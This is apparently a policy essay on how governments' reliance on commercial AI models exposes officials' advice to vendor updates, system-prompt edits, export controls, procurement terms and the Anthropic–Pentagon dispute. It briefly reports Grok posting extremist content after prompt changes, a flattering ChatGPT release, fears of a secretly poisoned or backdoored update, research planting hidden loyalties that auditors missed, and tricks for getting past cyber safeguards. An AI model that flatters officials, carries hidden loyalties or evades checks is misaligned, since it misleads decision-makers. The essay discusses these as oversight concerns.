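Hosting a model on a government network gives officials more time to check a new version. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that a deployed Claude model can't change by itself, and that the company has to train a complete replacement because it can't patch the model like ordinary software. The cloud host and the Pentagon then test the replacement with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with earlier results and with what people wrote. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. The tests are a safeguard, but they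 require people who know what a good answer looks like, and they could miss a fault that nobody thought to test for, as OpenAI's tests did.

Agencies could also use model updates to check for a suspected tilt. If a platform recorded the date of every model change, memos written before the change would serve as a comparison group, which is otherwise hard to find. About 9,800 similar memos from each side of the date would usually be enough to detect a two-point shift, though a new minister or budget in the same month could also cause one. Rerunning a fixed set of questions on both versions would avoid that problem for as long as the vendor kept the old version available.

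### System prompts

Whoever runs a chat service can rewrite its system prompt without retraining the model, and the change takes effect in the next conversation. xAI does this for Grok's own service, and GSA does it for USAi. In *Loyalty Capture*, changing two sentences of the system prompt shifted every model's recommendations.

On 14 May 2025 Grok's account on X, Elon Musk's social network, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 that morning, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person. It started publishing Grok's prompts, and promised to review employees' changes to them and to monitor answers around the clock.

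Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed outdated instructions that a software update had activated for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, which led it to repeat extremist views. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault.

Both explanations are plausible, but outsiders had to rely on xAI's account of who had changed what. Publishing the prompts helped a little. In July anyone could read a recently added instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could support them, and could see that xAI then removed it. But the published prompts didn't reveal the outdated instructions in time to prevent the posts.

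There is no public evidence that either incident affected a government version of Grok. xAI announced its government service on 14 July, a few days after the second incident, and GSA's offer came in September. Reuters had reported in May that Musk's cost-cutting team was using a customised Grok to analyse government data, and nobody has said publicly whether that version was affected. If it had its own prompt, it probably wasn't, since xAI traced both faults to the instructions for Grok's replies on X.

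Thousands of people could see those replies, so the faults became known within hours. But a government chatbot's answer usually goes to one official, who has nothing to compare it with.

An agency that writes its own system prompt is protected from a vendor's employee changing it, but the agency then has the power to change every answer. A minister's office could ask the platform team to add a line presenting the government's clinic policy in a good light. That would be normal in a tool for press officers, but it would bias the advice in a tool that officials use to evaluate the policy. Publishing the full prompt and every change to it would let officials check for such lines, with few drawbacks in most civilian departments.

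### The limits Anthropic wouldn't drop

A usage policy affects advice most visibly when the model refuses to answer, as Claude did with some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its policy at the Pentagon, but the policy still led to the biggest dispute so far between a government and an AI vendor.

By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

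In autumn 2025, while discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

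Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no vendor would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept, and said that otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats implied Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

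Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation. He also said no company doing business with the US military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, although the government later conceded that no law allowed him to order this.

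Agencies acted within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and leaders at Homeland Security called for firewalls to keep their staff off its tools. The director of the agency that oversees housing finance announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Most of the affected work had nothing to do with autonomous weapons, but a dispute over two military uses had changed which model officials consulted about mortgages and clinics.

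### Each side's case

The Pentagon argued that the armed forces must decide how to carry out lawful operations, without needing a supplier's permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made this argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank whose senior fellow filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that the military faces operational uncertainty if the vendor of an essential AI system reserves control over lawful uses.

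Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and its negotiator, warned in a memo that Claude would be a black box in the hands of a hostile company, possibly with "hidden biases or backdoors". He also complained that Anthropic had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. He later said the company had expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for an exception to its limits.

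The government first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude down or alter it during an operation. It dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach deployed models, and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version to reflect its own moral and policy judgements.

Anthropic replied that its limits were narrow and public, and had been in force for two years while officials praised the product and gave the company a top secret clearance. It said it had told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation in question. It added that the Pentagon could buy from another vendor at any time. Anthropic thought the government was punishing it for arguing in public.

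The fear of a poisoned update is reasonable. Researchers have planted hidden loyalties in models that auditors then failed to find, and a vendor that wanted to bias officials' advice would probably do it through training. This risk justifies testing every vendor's models rather than banning one vendor's. A company that states its limits openly gives less cause for suspicion than one that says nothing, though silence doesn't show bad intent.

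### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) barred agencies from enforcing the president's ban or instructing their staff to carry it out. On 27 August Lin, the judge in that court, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

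| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, which covers the military's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Can openly stated contract limits make a company a supply chain risk? | No, the law is about covert sabotage by an adversary | Yes, the company's motive doesn't matter |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
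| Did it owe Anthropic a hearing first? | Yes | No violation of due process |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Because the laws differ, the courts could in principle have reached different results on the two designations without either being wrong. But their rulings on free speech and due process are hard to reconcile.

Much of that conflict is about what caused the designation. Lin thought it was Anthropic's public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon hadn't raised the risk until the argument became public, and that Michael wrote to Amodei the day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal. The government had since worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which she found hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. In April, when the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, it had instead described a refusal by Anthropic as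 the impetus. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order. If the reason was a refusal to accept contract terms, the case looks more like an ordinary purchasing decision.

The judges also disagreed about how much the government must prove. Lin stressed that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its own tests would miss a tampered model. That lack of evidence doesn't establish that the tests would catch a subtle bias. At the May hearing, two of the appeals judges suggested that unpredictability and a lack of trust might be reason enough. One of them, Neomi Rao, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits the models the Pentagon kept.

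The majority ruled in September that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority read the words "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 law as requiring no bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deception. She warned that any contractor able to enforce limits the department finds unreasonable would now count as a risk. CCIA, a technology trade body that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern in its analysis, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

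Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its supply chain. ABC News reported that Lin's ruling also remained in effect. The ruling doesn't require anyone to buy Claude, but civilian agencies may, and in October the health department was trying hard to keep Claude.

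Members of the administration don't agree about the company either. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", and that Michael posted the next day that Anthropic was still a designated risk. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer, told FedScoop that the statements were contradictory.

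Other vendors could reasonably decide it is safer to accept the government's terms, or at least to object in private. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes. The public learned which uses Anthropic prohibited largely because the company argued about them openly. If the next dispute ends in a private compromise, officials may not know that anyone has changed the terms governing the model that advises them.

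### Access

Users notice when a model stops working. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department took Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of service for nearly three weeks. It used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners.

Before the general release, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic began restoring both models the next day. Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

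Anthropic also added new classifiers to block potentially harmful cybersecurity requests, including some that used tricks identified in outside reports to get round the earlier safeguards. The withdrawal therefore ended with a change in what the models would answer. The change may well have been sensible, but a security official who asked a legitimate question about a software flaw in July could have been refused an answer she would have got in early June.

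The withdrawal probably interrupted few ordinary briefings, because the models were so new and USAi doesn't offer Fable. It may have had more effect on the NSA, which had reportedly been using Mythos. On 23 June, while the models were out of service, The New York Times reported that the NSA had lost access to an Anthropic tool. The export controls may have been the cause, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

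A government that hosts a model itself is well protected against a vendor that wants to cut it off, but its officials still can't use the model once the government has ordered them to stop.

### Company, state or both

Governments can influence a model's advice without training the model or writing its prompt. They can choose which vendor's model officials use, as the president did when the State Department had to replace Claude. They can also ask for changes before approving a release and set contract terms, including the federal rules on political neutrality. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, that a new process involving the White House and AI companies could influence how the companies develop advanced models, though many details remain confidential.

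There are good reasons for governments to have some of this power. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its army fights, and someone has to stop a vendor from releasing a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. There is no public evidence that American officials have used the approval process to make a model's policy advice more favourable to them, and the known changes to Fable 5 were about cybersecurity.

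Much of the advice officials get from models is about the government itself. Suppose an official asks a model whether the president's favourite subsidy is working. The vendor knows that it can lose every federal customer within a week if it gets into a dispute with the administration. Even without an order to soften the answer, its staff might treat harsh answers about the administration as faults to correct in the next round of training, and accept flattering ones. The official would see only a slightly more positive summary, and could not tell whether the positive tone came from the company, the government or the evidence.

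The British government writes the prompts for some of its officials' tools, but an American company trains the models, and the American government can restrict them or ask for changes. When British officials ask for a summary of a trade dispute between the two countries, it could therefore come from a model that the American government had influenced.

Checking one vendor's model against another's gives less protection when a government has put the same pressure on every vendor, because both answers may have shifted in the same direction.

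## Whether procurement rules and buying from several vendors help

A department that relies on a few vendors runs three risks: it can lose access to a model, someone can change the model's advice without officials noticing, or many offices can accept the same mistake. Procurement rules deal best with the loss of a model, because they exist partly to keep suppliers from locking in their customers. Newer American rules also cover some changes to models. Shared mistakes are harder to address in a contract, because each contract covers one vendor's product.

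### What American contracts must contain

The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), on 3 April 2025. It told agencies to avoid "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". Their contracts must include protections against lock-in, such as "data and model portability", and must let them test the system regularly on data the vendor can't see. An agency that decides to leave a vendor should settle its "ongoing rights and access to any data or derived products".

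The memo's rules on changes to a model are weaker. It only encourages agencies to make vendors "roll-back to a previous version" when a new one performs badly, and agencies need only consider requiring notice of new features. It also exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems. Elsewhere it took effect on 30 September 2025, 180 days after it was issued. By then, all four vendors had announced their nearly free OneGov offers.

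M-25-21 requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI, whose output is the "primary basis" for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, safety or access to services. Ending the clinic subsidy could affect thousands of patients, but the agency can argue that the official's judgement was the primary basis for the decision. The extra precautions will therefore often not apply when an official takes advice from AI.

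GSA has since written more specific terms. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would let agencies export their documents and chat histories in a form that "must not otherwise create vendor lock-in situations". *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that a June revision kept the portability terms. GSA released the final clause in late September and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts, and that formal rulemaking will follow.

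Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, sets out the terms that matter most here:

- Before replacing or withdrawing a model, the vendor must make "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the successor alongside the old one, for 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is minor.
- Within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the model less truthful or weakens its safeguards, the vendor must tell the agency.
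- The agency may run its own automated tests on the system its staff actually use.
- When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the government's data and any custom versions of the model, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing.

The government can also suspend a model at any time. The clause covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which the June draft partly excluded, so it should apply to the assistants built into office software.

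### What British rules add

Britain relies more on general procurement law and guidance. Under the Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies must set at least three performance indicators for most contracts worth more than £5 million. A department could use one of these indicators to measure how often a model's summaries leave out important evidence. But departments have paid for many of their models through cloud contracts, where the indicators are more likely to measure whether the service is running.

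The Act also lets a department extend an existing supplier's work without competition if changing supplier would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties". This test is stricter than the appeal to continuity HHS made to keep Claude, but it gets easier to meet as an office builds more of its work around one model.

Under the government's AI Playbook, also from February 2025, teams should have "meaningful human control" and involve commercial staff early. A month later the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, raised concerns about a few large technology suppliers dominating the market. Neither the Act nor the Playbook guarantees officials a fixed period for testing a replacement model.

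### A second vendor in an outage and in an error

Suppose an agency needs 1,000 briefings a year. Each vendor's service is down when 1% of them are due, and each model makes a serious error in 10%. An official asks two vendors' models about every briefing and investigates whenever they disagree, always finding the right answer. At the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among frontier models, both models would be wrong in about 6% of briefings, as in the clinics example. In a year the agency can expect:

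| | One vendor | Two vendors, unrelated errors | Two vendors, correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings delayed by an outage | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Serious errors that remain | 100 | 10 | 60 |
| Disagreements to investigate | – | 180 | 79 |

The second vendor almost eliminates delays, reducing them from ten a year to one every ten years. It removes only 40% of the errors, and only if someone has time to investigate 79 disagreements, half of which will turn out to be cases where the first model was right. (These figures treat each briefing as a choice between two answers. Real models can be wrong in different ways, which makes some shared failures easier to spot.)

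Protection against outages also depends on the vendors being independent of each other. If half of each vendor's outages come from a shared cause, such as a cloud firm's failure, about five briefings a year are delayed even with a second vendor. A British department with three American vendors could lose all three through one US export order.

The other remedies have different strengths:

| Remedy | Losing a model | Hidden change | Shared error |
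|---|---|---|---|
| Several vendors | Strong, unless one cause stops them all | Some, if someone compares answers | Weak |
| Exit terms | Strong | None | None |
| Frozen version | Only until the vendor retires it | Strong | None |
| Logging | None | Some, afterwards | Some, if someone compares agencies |
| Open-weight or state-run model | Strong | Strong against the vendor, weak against the host | Depends on the model |
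| Human second opinion | Some, because work can continue | Some | Strong, if the person reads the evidence |

### Freezing a model and testing its replacement

A tool set to use a specific version of a model behaves the same way when the vendor updates its public chatbot, although a new system prompt or content filter can still change the answers. This protection ends when the vendor retires that version. Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after releasing it. Britain's GCS Assist was running on Sonnet 4.5 in October 2025. If the tool was still using that model this autumn, the Cabinet Office will have faced a similar deadline, though cloud hosts can set their own retirement dates.

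GSA's 30 days of side-by-side access to the old and new models help only an agency that has test questions ready and people to judge the answers. Zava likewise says the window is no use to a buyer without its own tests. Suppose the old model mentions the worst result in 80% of its summaries of clinic evaluations, and the new model does so in 60%. To detect the difference, an economist would need about 80 summaries from each model, which she could grade in a few days at ten minutes each. If the new model's rate were 75%, she would need about 1,100 from each, or more than 360 hours of grading. That is more than two people can do in 30 days, and the window for a minor version is only 15 days.

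The seven-day notice in GSA's terms would have done little about the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, because it could have arrived as late as 4 May and OpenAI had largely restored the earlier version by 29 April. The June draft's requirement to warn agencies 30 days before a planned material change would have given them time to look for the problem themselves. But OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem, and a vendor can't report a slight bias it hasn't identified.

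Agencies that buy through a reseller get less protection. If another company retires the underlying model, the reseller has five business days to tell the agency and only has to make its best efforts to provide the successor.

### Leaving a vendor and keeping records

An agency that leaves a vendor can take its documents and conversations, but the underlying model belongs to the vendor. If the agency suspects a year later that the model's advice on clinics was slanted, it can reread the old answers but may be unable to rerun the questions. The deletion rule protects secrets, but it also covers the fine-tuned models and search indexes that an investigator would want. An agency can avoid some of this loss by saving the prompts and answers and by directing the vendor in writing to keep the rest for a while.

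Records of the model's intermediate steps can reveal some omissions. The final clause requires vendors to provide a summary of these steps, including the sources the system retrieved, as far as the system records them. An auditor could see if the model never opened the evaluation with poor results, but the record would look normal if the model opened it and then left the result out of its answer. GSA acknowledges that the summary of steps is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

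Privacy rules make it harder for anyone outside an agency to find a recurring mistake. The June draft required vendors' logs to track processing "without capturing or displaying actual government data". The final clause also defines "government usage context", which includes records that together reveal how the government works. These limits on what a company can learn about its customer are sensible, but they mean the government would have to compare answers across agencies itself. It would need a small team with permission to read samples from several agencies.

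### Open-weight and national models

A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep using the same version for as long as it likes, without the developer's permission. More than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed a July 2026 letter supporting such models, partly because they help users avoid lock-in. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia, which also signed, thought GSA's June draft would shut out publishers of open-weight models, because they have no relationship with the government and so couldn't meet the draft's obligations. Nvidia has an interest in the matter because it sells the chips that run these models, but GSA accepted much of its argument. The final clause places the obligations on subcontractors that handle government data.

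Whether an open-weight model reduces shared errors depends on how it differs from the models already in use. In the agency with 1,000 briefings, suppose the second model is an open-weight one that is wrong in 20% of cases, twice as often as the first, and that their errors have a correlation of only 0.2. Hossain and colleagues found that correlation among weaker open-weight models, but the correlation between those and a frontier model may be higher. Both models would then be wrong in about 44 briefings, so comparing them would reveal 56 of the first model's 100 errors, compared with 40 if the second were a frontier model. But the official would have 212 disagreements to investigate instead of 79, and the first model would have been right in 156 of them, so an overworked office would probably stop investigating.

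One way for a country to have its own model is to build a fully open one, as Switzerland did with Apertus. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and published its training data and code as well as its weights. Researchers can therefore trace a mistake back to the text it came from, which they can't do with most open-weight models. GSA exempts "fully open" models like Apertus from some of the foreign-control terms that contractors must pass on, but does not exempt models whose developers publish only the weights.

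France's digital directorate built Albert, a set of AI tools for public servants, by adapting and hosting open-weight models that companies such as Meta and Mistral had already trained. This was cheaper than training a model from scratch, but Albert inherits any flaws from those companies' training. A French official who checked Albert's answer against another tool built on Meta's Llama might be relying on the same underlying model both times.

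Both routes also create a fixed cost. A government that hosts its own model pays for computers and engineers even when few officials use it, whereas an agency on OpenAI's or Anthropic's new terms pays only for what it uses. With a state-run model, the government controls hidden changes to it instead of a foreign company, and the government may want its own policies to look good.

### Requiring a human second opinion

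In the agency with 1,000 briefings, a colleague who reads the evidence herself and catches four in five errors would miss 20 errors. At two hours per briefing, this would take 2,000 hours a year, somewhat more than one full-time job. If she checked only the 100 briefings with the most at stake, she would need 200 hours and could expect to catch eight of their ten errors.

A rule that only requires human review wouldn't guarantee this. In a Scottish consultation, the people checking an AI tool's work spent a median of 23 seconds on each reply, and that counted as human review. A useful rule would require the reviewer to open the original documents and write down a view before reading the draft. Since the review takes two hours, an agency could check compliance from its timesheets. The GSA's March draft required vendors to provide a means for human oversight, but a contract with an AI vendor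 can't supply the economist to do the review.

### What the rules cost

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' association, warned GSA that strict terms would reduce the number of willing vendors and raise prices. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, objected to the compliance burden. Palantir, which supplies other companies' models on its own platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it doesn't control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule.

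GSA met some of these complaints. For example, if it terminates an order for cause, the vendor's liability for the cost of shutting down the system is limited to 25% of the order. The clause doesn't seem to have deterred the largest vendors, since Anthropic agreed to its 40% discount eight days after the clause became mandatory. Smaller firms have fewer lawyers and may react differently. If they stop selling to the government, it will depend more on a few vendors, even though the rules were meant to reduce that dependence.

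One drawback of testing a new model for 30 days is that the agency keeps using the old one, with its known mistakes, in the meantime. If the new version fixes an error in how the model reads clinic data, most officials would be better off switching at once. Testing is most useful for major versions, which can change many kinds of answer.

### Rules about political content

The most contentious terms concern the political content of models' answers to officials. An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The budget office issued guidance on applying them that December. GSA's March draft defined neutrality as not favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". Letson and colleagues noted that by June the ban on embedding partisan judgements extended to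 system prompts and the choice of training data.

There is a good case for a procurement rule requiring political neutrality. Officials who serve governments of either party need advice that doesn't favour one of them, and a vendor could easily introduce a bias without meaning to. But an administration that decides what counts as neutral can also bias the advice.

The final clause drops most of this language. Vendors must make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, the procurement lawyer, used that word to welcome the change, but noted that the executive order limits how far GSA can go. The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation said that phrase could mean very different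 things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the new wording was much less open to abuse, but said it still leaves a little room for an official to try to "force the hand of a vendor".

Under GSA's March draft, a model also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The June version left this ban largely unchanged, according to Letson and colleagues.

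A neutrality rule applies to every vendor, so if an administration used it to soften criticism of a favourite subsidy, comparing vendors' models might not reveal the change. Secret tests would make the change harder to detect. The March draft let the government withhold its benchmarks from vendors. This makes sense for factual questions, because a vendor could otherwise train its model to pass. For political content, GSA could publish the questions and marking scheme after each round of tests, so that outsiders could see which answers the government had counted as ideological.
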